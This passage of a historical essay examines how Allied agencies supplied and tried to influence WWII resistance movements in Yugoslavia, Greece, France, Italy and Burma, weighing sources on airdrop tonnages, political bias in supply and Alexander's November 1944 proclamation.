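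The liaison officers' reports were weaker evidence. Deakin landed inside a German encirclement and saw for himself that the Partisans could fight. But he relied largely on captured documents for the charge that Chetniks were collaborating. A Partisan officer, Vlatko Velebit, showed him the documents beside a stream where they swam, and later described this as "my system of indoctrinating Deakin". When the Partisans offered Deakin three captured Chetniks to question, he refused because he thought the British should keep out of a civil war.

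Brigadier Fitzroy Maclean, who joined Tito in September as Churchill's representative, recommended in November that Britain stop supporting Mihailović. He put the Partisans' strength at 220,000, up from the 65,000 the British had assumed a few months earlier. Williams finds that Maclean relied entirely on Partisan sources and had seen nothing of Serbia, where Mihailović was strongest.

### Whether SOE's Cairo office slanted the reports

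James Klugmann, a communist and Soviet agent, worked in the Yugoslav section of SOE's Cairo office and lobbied for Tito among the officers he briefed. A book reviewed by the International Churchill Society (2011) claims that a mole in the Cairo office doctored or withheld reports from officers with Mihailović, and that Maclean and Deakin passed on whatever Tito told them. The Independent suggests that John Cairncross, a Soviet agent at Bletchley Park, could also have slanted the evidence.

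Mihailović's side certainly got a poor hearing. Brigadier Charles Armstrong and Colonel Bill Bailey, the senior British officers with him, sent an analysis dated 7 November 1943, but it didn't reach the Foreign Office until 23 November, after Churchill had left for the conferences at Cairo and Tehran. The message was in 92 parts and must have taken days to encode and send, but Williams thinks only a hold-up in Cairo can explain the rest of the delay. Maclean, by contrast, had his own radio link outside SOE's control and handed his report to the Foreign Secretary in person. That difference would have favoured Tito even without a mole in the office.

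Cairo also misread Mihailović's order telling some followers to enlist with Milan Nedić, who ran Serbia's puppet government. They were to collect clothing and weapons and desert when called. The message arrived garbled and appeared to order collaboration, and the correction came too late to repair Mihailović's reputation.

Cripps argues against the conspiracy theory that Churchill read the decrypts himself and had done so long before he met anyone from SOE Cairo. Cairncross passed some of them to Moscow, but that did not alter what Churchill saw. The decrypts also included the text of a treaty between the Germans and Vojislav Lukačević, one of Mihailović's main commanders, for joint action against the Partisans. Williams, writing earlier, found no hard evidence that Mihailović himself collaborated with the Germans. The treaty does not prove that he did, but it makes the case against his movement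 stronger than she allowed.

The decision to arm the Partisans was based on good evidence, but the decision to abandon Mihailović completely is harder to defend. German messages contained little about whom Serbs wanted to govern them, and the officers who did know had trouble getting their reports to London.

### More than 18,000 tons, mostly late

RAF records show that Tito's Partisans had received almost no Allied supplies by October 1943 and got very little before April 1944, when they were already much stronger than Mihailović's movement. Their largest force, in Croatia, could hope for one aircraft load a week in good weather, and none came in November or December. The records contradict some of Mihailović's defenders, who argue that Allied supplies created Tito's army. Ritchie quotes one of them, David Martin, who wrote that Tito had become the "monopolistic beneficiary" of greatly increased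 aid by October 1943.

Williams, however, reports that the Partisans got most of the extra flights in the autumn of 1943 and all the cargo shipped across the Adriatic. Both accounts can be right, because there were so few flights that even a large share of them brought little. Captured weapons probably mattered more that autumn. In a speech quoted in Davidson's *Partisan Picture*, Tito claimed that Italy's surrender had brought him arms and 80,000 recruits.

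Deliveries rose steeply once the Allies had bases in southern Italy. An American transport group at Brindisi landed behind German lines 18 times in April 1944 and 194 times in July, almost always in Yugoslavia. By landing, the aircraft could bring heavier cargo, including twelve 75-millimetre guns and 24 mules in August, and evacuate wounded Partisans who would otherwise have slowed their army down. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* gives the wartime total flown to Yugoslavia as more than 18,150 short tons (about 16,200 British tons), one and a half times as much as France received.

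The same history credits these supplies with making "the difference between victory and defeat". But they came too late to explain how the Partisans survived 1943 or overtook the Chetniks. They may well have determined how quickly Tito won, though, especially in Serbia, where the British chose to arm his men even though he had little support. Williams calls this taking sides in the civil war, which seems right.

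She concludes that SOE's involvement brought no significant military advantage. Ann Lane's study of British policy, reviewed in H-Soz-Kult, judges the policy a success in the end because Tito broke with Moscow in 1948 and Yugoslavia became a useful buffer for the West, which nobody in London could have counted on in 1943.

### Greece: the agreement of July 1943

ELAS, the army of the communist-led National Liberation Front (EAM), was the strongest Greek guerrilla force. Its main rival was EDES, led by Napoleon Zervas. Both helped an SOE party destroy the Gorgopotamos railway viaduct in November 1942. According to a New Zealand war history on NZETC, the two bands were then small and had hardly any weapons. SOE's men stayed in Greece, and arms then arrived from the Middle East. By the end of 1943 ELAS had an estimated 20,000 fighters and EDES 5,000.

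The British mission began negotiating in March 1943 to stop the bands from attacking each other. On 5 July, according to MDWiki's *National Bands Agreement*, it agreed with ELAS, EDES and a smaller group, EKKA, on a joint headquarters under Britain's Middle East command. The Foundation of the Hellenic World records that EAM and ELAS got three of the six seats, while EDES, EKKA and the British got one each.

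ELAS owed this share partly to its size and the timing. The Allies were about to land in Sicily and wanted the Germans to expect an attack on Greece. The guerrillas were to help with a wave of sabotage called Animals, which the planners thought impossible without ELAS. The British therefore needed help from a movement they hoped to control, and they were already uneasy about it. A catalogue entry for the mission's papers, King's College London's *Correspondence, Jul 1943, between Middle East Command and the British Military Mission* (1943), lists both the agreement and concerns about what might happen to the arms after the war.

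After the landings, the British needed ELAS less. ELAS's side demanded the ministries of the interior, justice and war in a post-war government, and the Greek politicians in Egypt refused. That autumn, ELAS and EDES fought each other openly. The Foundation reports that the British stopped sending military supplies to ELAS and sent much more to EDES.

The pressure came just as ELAS found another source of weapons. After Italy surrendered in September, ELAS took over the arms of the Pinerolo Division, an Italian formation in central Greece. The Greek newspaper Proto Thema describes how an ELAS regiment used Italian weapons against German troops who attacked along the mountain road between Ioannina and Trikala on 17 October. The regiment held out for a week, supported by guns firing Pinerolo shells, while most of its division was away attacking Zervas. ELAS could thus fight the Germans and EDES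 in the same week without British deliveries.

Gold was a separate form of help. The mission paid large sums locally to feed and clothe the guerrillas, and a British file summarised by History Commons discusses a reserve of gold sovereigns kept in Greece for emergencies. Stopping the gold could hurt the guerrillas sooner than stopping the guns, because they had to eat every day, while a captured rifle stayed useful for years if its owner could find ammunition. It would have hurt ELAS less than EDES, because ELAS controlled more of the countryside and could collect food there. Gold was also harder for the British to control once paid out, since the recipient could save it or buy weapons with it, as SOE had wanted Mihailović to do.

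The bands agreed to a truce at Plaka early in 1944 that gave each its own territory. British supplies had probably helped Zervas survive until then, but they had not weakened ELAS. When the Germans withdrew that autumn, 6,000 ELAS fighters destroyed a force of 9,000 Greek collaborators at Kilkis, according to Close (1993). In December British troops fought ELAS in Athens.

Greece received far fewer supplies than Yugoslavia. American aircraft delivered about 900 short tons to Greece, roughly a third of the Allied total, so that total was about 2,700 short tons.

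### Whether the French communists went short on purpose

French communists long complained that London withheld weapons from their fighters, the Francs-Tireurs et Partisans (FTP), for political reasons. De Gaulle's staff, who helped decide who received RF Section's supplies, certainly had a motive, since they did not want a rival army. Jean Moulin had already cut off the FTP's money for disobedience. Emmanuel d'Astier had reassured Churchill about French rivalries when asking him for more arms.

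Poor contact would have left the French communists short of arms even if nobody had decided to withhold them for political reasons. They had at first preferred to fight in towns, where aircraft could not drop fifteen containers. They were also wary of taking orders from London, so they had fewer of the contacts through which arms arrived. Almost everyone in the maquis was short of weapons and ammunition, whatever their politics.

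A ban on arming communists would also have been difficult to enforce, because F Section worked separately from de Gaulle and its organisers could arm whoever seemed useful. The leading maquis commander in the hills south-east of Limoges, Georges Guingouin, was a communist, and an F Section team worked with him in the summer of 1944. That area was among the targets of the American bombers' mass drop on 25 June, and on 14 July the country between Limoges and Brive got 2,491 of the 3,780 containers. Not all of them went to communists, but anyone trying to keep arms from the FTP would have dropped them elsewhere.

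Some groups may still have missed a delivery because of political suspicion, especially in 1943, when so few aircraft were flying that a small preference for one group could leave another with nothing. Foot's totals cannot show whether this happened because they do not divide the recipients by party. A fair test would compare communist and non-communist groups in the same district with equally good radio links. On the evidence here, bad contact and the general shortage explain more than a deliberate policy does.

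By the summer of 1944 the British also had less reason to worry about communists in France than in Greece, because a large Allied army had landed in France and most of the French resistance had accepted de Gaulle's leadership.

### When withholding supplies changed a movement's conduct

Mihailović was the leader most exposed to British pressure, because he had no other Allied sponsor. In September 1943 Armstrong brought him a promise of much larger deliveries. His men then carried out the kind of open attacks the British had wanted from him for two years. They blew up four railway bridges around Mokra Gora in a single day, and about 2,500 men took Višegrad and destroyed its bridge. They attacked partly because of the promise, and partly because Italy had just surrendered and many Chetniks thought an Allied landing was near.

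The British gave Mihailović nothing in return for his attacks. His supplies got worse, the BBC credited the attacks to the Partisans, and Partisan troops moved into territory he had just gained. He went back to saving his strength and fighting Tito.

In December SOE Cairo demanded that Mihailović cut the railways in the Ibar and Morava valleys, and expected him to refuse. Cripps writes that he failed to act. Williams, drawing on messages from the British officers with him, writes that he agreed and asked for explosives and an extension until mid-January. In her account, London had already decided to drop him and called the operation off because success would have removed its stated reason for doing so. Her account is more detailed and more convincing.

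SOE had also meant to use individual supply flights as rewards in Serbia. Its officers with the Chetniks and the Partisans were to send supplies to commanders who avoided civil war and withhold them from those who did not. Cairo undermined the plan by failing to supply Chetnik commanders who cooperated, and by sending aircraft to others just after the local officer had asked it to stop. Williams found little sign that anyone tried the method with the Partisans.

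Officials in Cairo rejected even threatening to withhold supplies from Tito. Maclean thought the Partisans would help the Allies in proportion to the material they received, but he made clear that no outsider would direct their strategy. Tito had captured weapons, could hope for Soviet aid, and was tying down German troops that the British wanted kept away from Italy. In 1944 a British diplomat assured the Americans that supplies to Partisans in Serbia would stop at the first hint that they were being used in the civil war. But the Partisans restricted where liaison officers could go, so nobody could reliably check how the supplies were used.

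Supplies had some influence on what Tito was willing to say. Georgi Dimitrov, his contact in Moscow, advised him to show "a necessary flexibility" about King Peter so that the British and Americans would keep sending aid. Tito gave up nothing important in return. His assembly had already barred the king from returning until the people decided whether to keep the monarchy.

The British also had to stop other sponsors from stepping in. Papers published by the CIA show that in March 1944 William Donovan of OSS sent Roosevelt a report from an American officer with Mihailović and a memorandum on the British request that both countries withdraw. Donovan wanted to keep a mission with Mihailović, but Churchill persuaded Roosevelt to go along with British policy.

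Cutting supplies gave the British the most influence over a movement that depended on those supplies and could believe it would get more by obeying. The tactic failed with ELAS, which had Italian weapons, and the British hardly dared try it with Tito. Even with Mihailović it had a drawback, because the less they sent him, the more his commanders turned to the Italians for arms, which the Italians wanted used against the Partisans.

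## Italy: supply of the partisans and Alexander's proclamation of November 1944

Italy's surrender in September 1943 gave weapons to guerrillas in Yugoslavia and Greece and started an armed resistance in Italy itself. The Germans held the country north of a line between Naples and Rome, and Mussolini set up a Fascist republic under their protection. Italian soldiers who could not get home went into the hills, many with their army weapons, according to the American Economic Association's *Radio war* (2020).

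SOE had not prepared the partisan bands. Since 1940 it had looked for Italian agents among emigrants in Britain and North America and in prisoner-of-war camps, but Berrettini reports in *Set Italy ablaze!* that SOE had no Italians in training in October 1941. In January 1943 one Italian told a recruiter that helping the British would be like an Englishman helping the Germans to invade England.

### Growth in the summer of 1944

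*War of the Waves* (Gagliarducci, Onorato and colleagues, 2020) estimates that there were a few thousand active partisans in the autumn of 1943 and tens of thousands a year later. Airdrops contributed little at first. From June to November 1943, an RAF squadron near Algiers completed 29 sorties to Italy, and the arrangements on the ground were so poor that the Germans captured many agents. American transports had completed only 30 sorties to Italy by the end of June 1944.

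*The Army Air Forces in World War II* puts the wartime total of supplies dropped to partisans in Italy at more than 6,490 short tons (about 5,800 British tons), a little over half of what France received. American aircraft dropped 68 per cent of this. British and Polish crews dropped the remaining 2,100 short tons or so, mostly before December 1944, so the partisans did have some foreign weapons that summer.

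The partisans did not have nearly enough weapons for the people who joined after the Allies took Rome on 4 June. Cacciatore (2019), in *Working with the enemy*, a study of British relations with the partisans, describes bands in Piedmont that could not fight large engagements because so many recruits were unarmed. Partisans took over whole valleys in the Alps and Apennines and proclaimed small republics, often because German divisions had left for the front. Some partisan leaders thought it was a mistake to hold territory. In July a member of the communist-led Garibaldi brigades pointed out that the Allies had sent weapons for guerrilla warfare, which were useless for defending a position.

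Supply may still have encouraged the growth indirectly. In Cacciatore's account, the bands expanded on the assumption that drops would keep increasing.

### Broken promises in the autumn

Supply drops became rarer from August. London had reduced Italy's allocation so that more aircraft could supply Yugoslavia, but nobody explained this to the British liaison officers living with the bands. Squadron Leader Beckett, near Tolmezzo in the north-east, reported perfect flying weather in September but no aircraft. By mid-October he had 6,000 partisans who were suffering heavy losses and doing the Germans very little harm, and he asked, "Is policy to help or not?"

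Captain Wilcockson, near Modena, thanked headquarters for its congratulations but said he would exchange all such messages for five rifle rounds. The partisan leaders had told him they were keeping their last bullet for him, and he added that they had three left. When Major Johnson did get a delivery, it included woollen underpants instead of the ammunition he had asked for.

The worst case was Monte Grappa, in the Veneto. Captain Brietsche persuaded the partisans there to hold their ground and make the mountain a "second Verdun", because he expected a generous supply of arms. The arms did not come in time. The Germans overran the mountain, carried out mass executions and displayed hanged partisans in the nearby town of Bassano. As in the Vercors, light weapons would probably not have saved the position, but this time a British officer had encouraged the partisans to defend it.

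People in London protested too. On 9 September the Foreign Office asked whether the Italians could have more supplies at Yugoslavia's expense, and was told that there were too few aircraft. Lord Selborne, the minister responsible for SOE, wrote to Churchill on 26 October that he had called out the Italian partisans on instructions, and argued that after that "it is not fair to let it drop like a hot potato".

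By then the weather really was bad. An American bomber squadron that had come to help in September could fly on seven nights in October, when it attempted 85 sorties and completed 33. That month the Germans attacked around Udine and in the Ossola valley, on the Swiss border, where they destroyed the best known of the partisan republics. On 22 October No. 1 Special Force, SOE's branch in Italy, warned that it might have to try to withdraw its missions if it did not have a suitable airfield by 15 November.

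### What Alexander told the partisans

General Harold Alexander, who commanded the Allied armies in Italy, sent the partisans new instructions by radio on 13 November. He told them to stop large-scale organised operations, save their ammunition and wait for orders. He explained that rain and mud were slowing the Allied advance and that few nights would be fit for supply flights. He also told them to attack Germans and Fascists when good opportunities arose and to be ready for the next advance. *La resistenza*, Italian university course notes from the Facoltà di Scienze della Comunicazione, quotes part of this passage, which critics of the message often forgot.

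The military reasoning behind the proclamation was sound. At the end of August the Allies had attacked the Gothic Line, the German defences across the Apennines between Florence and Bologna, but by late October the offensive had stalled. Without an Allied advance to draw German troops away, large bands were easy to surround, and many were already breaking up into smaller groups. In mid-October some local leaders had stopped taking recruits because they could not arm, clothe or feed them.

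But the instructions were hard to follow. Many partisans were deserters or draft evaders who could not safely go home for the winter. Spindler, in *Autumn and Winter 1944/45*, describes the Fascist government's October offer of amnesty to partisans who would dig trenches and fortifications for the Germans. Many exhausted fighters accepted, at least for a time, and an Allied order to lie low can only have made the offer more attractive. The Germans could also hear the order by radio and infer that they could probably spare troops for operations against the partisans.

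The November proclamation was also an abrupt change of tone. *Alexander's Orders To Italian Patriots* (Manawatu Times, 1944) reports that in May Alexander had asked the partisans to intensify their attacks wherever they could, though he said the time for a mass movement had not come. *La missione del C.L.N.A.I. al Sud* (Catalano, 1955) calls the November message disappointing and bitter, and says it fed distrust of the Allies. Commander Holdsworth of No. 1 Special Force agreed with much of the criticism. Ten days after the broadcast, he told General Maitland Wilson, the Allied supreme commander in the Mediterranean, that bands far from home had to keep fighting to hold together.

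In London on 12 December, an MP asked the war secretary to explain Alexander's message. The war secretary refused to give the reasons for it, but denied any wish to abandon the partisans "to the tender mercies of the Germans" (Hansard, 1944).

The broadcast cannot have caused the defeats on Monte Grappa and in the Ossola, which had already happened, but it may have contributed to later losses by lowering morale. In the last week of December a German drive scattered two partisan divisions around Piacenza that had armed some 7,000 men. The historian Santo Peli estimates that only 20,000 to 30,000 partisans were still in arms after the autumn and winter sweeps. Cold, hunger and lack of ammunition would have severely reduced the bands even without the broadcast.

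### Deliveries after the broadcast

The Allies probably did not mean to abandon the partisans, since they assigned a whole transport group to supply them. The group's first six C-47s flew on 22 November, nine days after Alexander's broadcast. American deliveries to Italy rose sharply that month and stayed high until the end of the war.

| Dates | American unit | Short tons dropped in Italy |
|---|---|---|
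| 9 to about 22 September 1944 | 885th Bombardment Squadron | 59 |
| October 1944 | 885th Bombardment Squadron | About 54, at September's average load |
| 22 November 1944 to 9 January 1945 | 62nd Troop Carrier Group | 494 |
| 11 January to 7 May 1945 | 64th Troop Carrier Group | 1,800 |
| January to May 1945 | 2641st Special Group | 1,260 |

The last three rows add up to 3,554 short tons, or 55 per cent of everything aircraft dropped to the Italian partisans during the war. The charge of abandonment fits much better with August to October, when the Allies had encouraged people to fight and then sent their aircraft elsewhere.

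Even so, many partisans would not have noticed an improvement in November. The transports flew mainly to the mountains within 100 miles north-west of Pistoia, just behind the German front. Between 11 and 20 December one squadron flew 38 sorties to a single target north of La Spezia but dropped no more than 16 tons. Bands in the eastern Alps were further away and depended more on bombers. In December No. 1 Special Force was still complaining that the failure to supply the partisans had damaged Allied prestige.

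By Peli's figures, partisan numbers recovered to 80,000 in March and 130,000 just before the final rising in April. The winter deliveries must have helped the surviving bands re-equip, but by spring people also had good reason to expect an Allied victory.

### The December agreement

The partisans needed money as well as arms, and they wanted official recognition. Their political leadership, the Committee of National Liberation for Northern Italy (CLNAI), included the communists and the other anti-Fascist parties. In October Allied representatives in Switzerland invited the committee to send a delegation south. They wanted to know whether it could keep order after the Germans left and before Allied troops arrived. A British colonel asked Concetto Marchesi, a communist professor, what would happen to a band leader who refused to obey the committee. Marchesi replied that it would treat him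 as an enemy.

The committee chose its chairman, Alfredo Pizzoni, along with Ferruccio Parri of the left-wing Action Party and the communist Giancarlo Pajetta. Edgardo Sogno, a partisan organiser whom the British trusted, went too, although the committee had refused to appoint him. By the time they reached Rome in November, the Allied offensive had failed and the Allies needed them less urgently. The Italian prime minister, Ivanoe Bonomi, told the delegates he had no power over the matter.

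At a meeting with Wilson on 23 November, Pizzoni said the committee controlled about 90,000 partisans, most of them in the mountains. It had perhaps twice as many supporters in the towns, but few were armed. He had heard that the Allies might pay 100 million lire a month and asked for 160 million. A British general objected to paying a fixed sum per partisan, because the movement also had to buy food and store it in factories. Wilson suggested adding a block grant for each area. He promised as much help as possible through the winter, but warned that the weather and the number of aircraft would limit it.

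The two sides signed an agreement on 7 December. It had three main parts.

- The Allies would pay up to 160 million lire a month, about £400,000 at their official exchange rate.
- The committee would follow the Allied commander's instructions, and its military leader had to be an officer he accepted. General Raffaele Cadorna, a regular soldier, already held the post, with Parri and the communist Luigi Longo as his deputies.
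- When the Germans withdrew, the partisans would keep order and protect factories until an Allied military government arrived. They would then obey its orders, including any order to disband and hand over their weapons.

The full subsidy came to about 1,800 lire a month for each of Pizzoni's 90,000 partisans, before deducting any spending in the towns. It gave the Allies some control, because they could stop paying at any time. The promise to disarm was much harder to enforce. The delegates had asked for whole partisan units to join the Italian army instead, and had warned Bonomi's government that many bands could easily evade an order to disarm. The Allies had a new reason to insist on disarmament, since British troops had begun fighting the Greek communists in Athens only days before.

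Later that month, the Italian government recognised the committee as its representative in the north. The Socialists on the committee, who had no delegate in Rome, said they would not endorse the agreement.

### Whether communist bands went short

Italian partisans and some historians accused the British of keeping communist bands short of arms. The suspicion was understandable, because the communists had the most bands, British diplomats disliked the idea of arming them, and the shortage began just as the movement was growing fastest. After the Germans retook the Ossola, partisans there said the Allies had withheld heavy weapons from them because of their politics.

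Cacciatore finds little support for this in SOE's files, where officers judged bands mainly by their ability to fight Germans. Late in the war SOE did start to prefer some bands, but based on their location. It wanted to supply the north-east generously, even if the north-west went short, because the Germans would retreat through the north-east. The American transports still flew mainly to the north-western Apennines, probably because they were closer.

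The files might not record a political motive, but the pattern of supply can also be evidence. A plan to favour the Allies' political friends would surely have included Sogno's own network, Franchi, which had British backing and existed partly to arrange drops. Yet in February 1945 partisans in Piedmont complained that Franchi's requests had gone unanswered, and that all the supplies dropped in their area had come at the request of the OSS mission.

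Competition between SOE and OSS could still produce results that looked political. That same month a British officer in Liguria, Lieutenant Colonel McMullen, protested that another mission had ordered a drop without telling him. The drop had armed a political minority without the knowledge of the local Garibaldi commanders, who at once suspected the Allies of plotting against them. McMullen asked to be withdrawn if the system continued. Some local officers may well have favoured non-communists, but the general shortage explains most of the partisans' complaints.

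### Sunspots and the BBC

Partisans also relied on the BBC's Italian service, which carried coded messages about drops and operations as well as news. Its effect is hard to measure, because towns with good reception might have differed from others in ways that also affected the resistance. Northern towns, for example, were closer to the transmitters and further from the front.

Gagliarducci and colleagues avoided this problem by using sunspots. The BBC's medium-wave signal reached Italy at night by bouncing off the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere. Sunspots alter this layer, so reception changed from month to month, and by different amounts in different places, for reasons unrelated to the war. The researchers used software to predict the signal in each town, then compared each town with itself in other months, while allowing for anything that affected all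 towns in the same month.

The study had no monthly record of partisan attacks, so it counted episodes in which Germans or Fascists killed at least one person in response to resistance, such as reprisals and round-ups. Its main sample covers 5,873 municipalities, mostly from ten months before the liberation of the provincial capital to one month after. On average, a municipality had 0.05 episodes a month, or one every 20 months.

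An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) in signal strength added 0.16 episodes a month, about three times the average. The exact size is doubtful. The standard deviation includes permanent differences between towns and seasonal changes, which the comparison removes, so this estimate probably describes a bigger change in reception than sunspots usually caused. Using a statistical model designed for counts, the researchers calculated an increase of almost twice the average, but compounding the same coefficient properly would give more than four times.

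The evidence that an effect exists is stronger. Better reception did not significantly increase killings unrelated to the resistance, such as racial murders or violence during a retreat. The researchers also replaced the real signal with 1,000 invented ones, based on sunspots from 1947 to 2017, and almost none produced an effect as large.

The researchers conclude that the BBC mainly helped existing partisans to coordinate, rather than persuading people to join. Good reception in earlier months made no difference, though it should have if broadcasts had gradually won people over. Fascist radio and the Allied stations in southern Italy, which broadcast mainly propaganda, had no visible effect either. But the researchers had no data on what the coded messages said in each place, so part of the BBC's effect may come from the weapons that partisans collected after hearing about a drop.

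The outcome is also a grim measure of success. Better reception raised the number of episodes with civilian victims by more than four times the average, and those with partisan victims by twice the average. The researchers attribute this difference to partisans attacking and then hiding, which led the Germans and Fascists to take revenge on unarmed people nearby. Some of the increase could reflect harsher reprisals rather than more resistance.

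The effect was about two-thirds larger in the period from four months before a provincial capital's liberation to one month after. When the researchers added places and months far from the fighting, the estimate shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Instructions from London seem to have mattered most when an Allied army was close enough to take advantage of an attack.

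## Burma and Malaya: guerrillas armed by Detachment 101 and Force 136

In northern Burma the Americans recruited guerrillas themselves, to help an army advance, and dropped them weapons, wages and even rice. Italian partisans, by contrast, had formed bands before the Allies sent them much, and found most of their food locally.

When Japan took Burma in 1942, it cut the road that carried supplies to China, and the Allies had to fly them over the Himalayas instead. General Joseph Stilwell, the American commander in the region, wanted to retake northern Burma, especially the airfield at Myitkyina, because Japanese fighters based there threatened the transport aircraft. OSS sponsored resistance in Burma through a unit called Detachment 101, and SOE did so through its South-East Asian branch, which took the name Force 136 in 1944.

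### The lost agents of 1943

Detachment 101 reached India in the summer of 1942 with 21 men, none of whom had seen combat. Stilwell had told its commander, Carl Eifler, that he wanted to hear "booms coming out of the jungle", and Eifler believed he had ninety days to impress him. Sacquety reports in *The Failures of Detachment 101 and its Evolution* that only one of six overlapping long-range missions in 1943 succeeded, and that more than a dozen agents died.

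The successful mission, A Group, parachuted in south of Myitkyina in February to blow up three railway bridges. It consisted of eight men from the British Commonwealth, most of whom had worked in Burma's timber or mining industries, and four Kachins, the main people of the northern hills. A faulty timer set off one charge early. That bridge fell, but the explosion alerted the Japanese, and the other two teams had to flee. The group lost one man. Luckily for the group, the Japanese blamed the explosion on the Chindits, a British raiding force that was nearby.

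B Group's six men jumped in daylight on 24 February near Lawksawk, in the Shan States further south. From the aircraft, William Peers, who later commanded the detachment, saw villagers streaming towards the drop zone from every direction. The Japanese captured and killed the whole group. In March Eifler landed six more agents from boats on the west coast, and the detachment never saw them again.

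Nobody had scouted either landing place on the ground. Stilwell had so few transport aircraft that he would spare only one for B Group, and Peers had let the group's eager leader decide whether to jump. But A Group was the only one of the six missions to work in a Kachin area, and the detachment's later history suggests that this mattered most.

### Kachin country as a base

The detachment did much better when its men went in on foot. In December 1942 a small party moved south from Fort Hertz, the only outpost the Allies still held in northern Burma, and began recruiting Kachins. By the end of 1943 the detachment had six bases behind Japanese lines, according to Peers's *Intelligence Operations of OSS Detachment 101*. Each had a small group of Kachins who guarded it, laid minor ambushes and passed on news by runner.

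The Kachins were pro-British and had suffered badly under the Japanese. They also knew and liked Americans, because missionaries had lived among them for decades and given their language a written form. Some had served in the Burma Rifles, a colonial regiment, and could lead the others. Detachment 101 flew promising recruits to India for three to five months of training as agents, and most of them learned to send Morse at 25 to 45 words a minute.

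No portable radio then available could reach India from northern Burma, so Detachment 101 built its own. Each agent who parachuted in also carried a pigeon in a small bamboo cage. After testing the radio, the agent released the pigeon with a coded note, either to report that all was well or to give a location for dropping another set. Peers found the birds highly reliable up to two or three hundred miles. Pigeons would have helped the Jedburgh teams in France whose radios broke in the drop.

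Some of the detachment's successes led to Japanese reprisals against local people. One agent worked out how to direct pilots to Japanese supply dumps hidden under the jungle canopy. The Japanese guessed that somebody on the ground was guiding the bombers and began shooting any Kachin they saw near the dumps. The detachment had to stop these operations for a time.

### Stilwell's order to expand

Stilwell's Chinese divisions began their advance on Myitkyina in the winter of 1943–44. Stilwell told Detachment 101 to increase its guerrillas to about 3,000 and gave it the weapons, staff and aircraft to do so. He would approve 10,000 if they proved useful. Peers took over the unit around this time because Eifler had never recovered from a head injury during the boat landing.

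By June 1944 there were some 3,300 guerrillas, according to Sacquety's *A Special Forces Model*. Two companies of Kachins had just guided American infantry and Chinese troops over the mountains to the Myitkyina airfield. A scout weak from a snakebite led the last stretch on horseback, along disused trails. The Allies surprised the Japanese and took the airfield on 17 May.

The town should have fallen next. The detachment's agents had been in and out of it and estimated the garrison at about 300, close to the 275 that Japanese prisoners later gave. But two Chinese battalions mistook each other for the enemy and suffered such heavy casualties that they had to withdraw. The Japanese rushed in reinforcements, and the siege lasted eleven weeks.

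Stilwell's regular troops were stuck, so he told Peers to go ahead and raise the 10,000 guerrillas. They ambushed roads and trails around Myitkyina and shot at rafts on the Irrawaddy, which the Japanese used to bring in supplies and evacuate their wounded. A typical ambush lasted five or ten minutes, and then the Kachins scattered and met elsewhere. The Japanese abandoned the town at the start of August.

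Sacquety concludes that Detachment 101 "tipped the balance" in northern Burma. This seems too generous for the siege. More than 30,000 Allied soldiers surrounded the town, and the guerrillas did not stop the garrison from growing to around 5,000. Their best contributions were probably the surprise at the airfield and the information they gave the air force. They also required little Allied manpower, since only about 90 Americans and Britons were in the field with them that August.

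### Rice, silver and opium

The guerrilla force could grow only as fast as aircraft could supply it. Sacquety's *Wings Over Burma* and his study of Myitkyina give weights for the detachment's airdrops.

| Period | Pounds dropped | British tons |
|---|---|---|
| November to mid-December 1943 | 84,000 | 38 |
| June 1944 | 251,500 | 112 |
| July 1944 | 310,000 | 138 |
| August 1944 | 850,000 | 379 |
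| October 1944 | Over 1,000,000 | Over 446 |
| March 1945 | 1,476,942 | 659 |

In March 1945 alone, Detachment 101 received 70 per cent of what aircraft had delivered to all of France in the first three months of 1944. Divided among 10,000 guerrillas, that was 148 pounds each. French maquisards had received, on average, at most about a fifth of that by the start of 1944.

Much of the difference was food. That month the detachment's reserve stocks were 69 per cent rations by weight. If rations made up the same share of the drops, each guerrilla received about 3.3 pounds of food a day, probably enough to live on without asking villagers for more.

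The American air force standardised the loads it dropped to Detachment 101. It made up different rations for different soldiers, since Hindus would not eat beef, Muslims would not eat pork and the Chinese needed a lot of rice. The detachment calculated each group's food from its size and the time since its last drop. Packers half-filled a sack with 35 pounds of rice and sewed it inside a second sack, so that crews could push it out without a parachute. A falling sack could kill anyone who tried to catch it. Ammunition and radios went down by parachute, often in bamboo baskets that cost less than four dollars each and held 450 pounds. Excluding the flight, packing and dropping a ton by parachute cost $1,910, even with cheap burlap parachutes, compared with $94 for a ton dropped without parachutes.

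Supply drops still failed in bad weather. Lieutenant Daniel Mudrinich recalled missing two or three drops in a row during the monsoon and eating mouldy rice for up to a month. One band of eighty solved the problem by raiding Japanese stores and carrying its supplies on captured elephants. Japanese fighter planes also threatened the flights at first. On 18 January 1944 they shot down three transports on one supply run, killing 23 people.

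Detachment 101 paid its guerrillas in silver rupees and opium. It also dropped cloth, salt and yarn, which the hill villages hadn't been able to get since the Japanese invasion, and often let local people keep the parachutes.

None of this gave the Americans full control. The Kachins had no formal contracts and sometimes left. In June 1944, a group of 110 Marus, members of a Kachin sub-tribe, deserted with their weapons after hearing that Chinese troops were looting their villages. They fought the Chinese, who were America's allies, for three weeks. The Chinese reported 75 dead, but OSS intelligence thought the number was nearer 400.

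### Fighting away from home

Detachment 101's guerrilla force reached about 10,000 in early 1945, just as it was moving out of Kachin country. Coulombe (2015), in *Learning on the Move, OSS Detachment 101 Special Operations in Burma*, describes the trouble this caused. The Kachins became reluctant to fight and said the Shans should fight for their own country. Many Shans, who had sympathised with the Japanese in 1943, now wanted to join the winning side. Large numbers of them deserted within days. Kachins and Burmese in mixed units fought each other.

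In March the Allies took Lashio and Mandalay, and Detachment 101 began sending its guerrillas home. Then it received orders to clear the road from the southern Shan States to Thailand, because the regular divisions were leaving for China. Peers refused to recall anyone he had discharged, so he asked for volunteers and assembled about 3,000 men, including Shans, Burmese and Karens.

These men had to attack prepared positions with nothing heavier than mortars. In May one battalion, commanded by Patrick Maddox, who had blown up A Group's bridge, fought off suicidal Japanese charges at Lawksawk, where B Group had vanished two years earlier. The battalion lost heavily, and one of its company commanders blamed headquarters for using guerrillas as infantry. By Peers's account, the campaign killed over 1,200 Japanese and more than 300 of the detachment's own people, far more than it lost in any other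 period. The detachment disbanded on 12 July.

Detachment 101 came closer to creating a guerrilla army than any sponsor in the European cases. Once Stilwell supplied weapons and aircraft, a few small bands grew to 10,000 fighters in a little over a year. But the Kachins' goodwill already existed, and the disasters of 1943 suggest that money and aircraft could not easily have replaced it.

### How the detachment counted enemy dead

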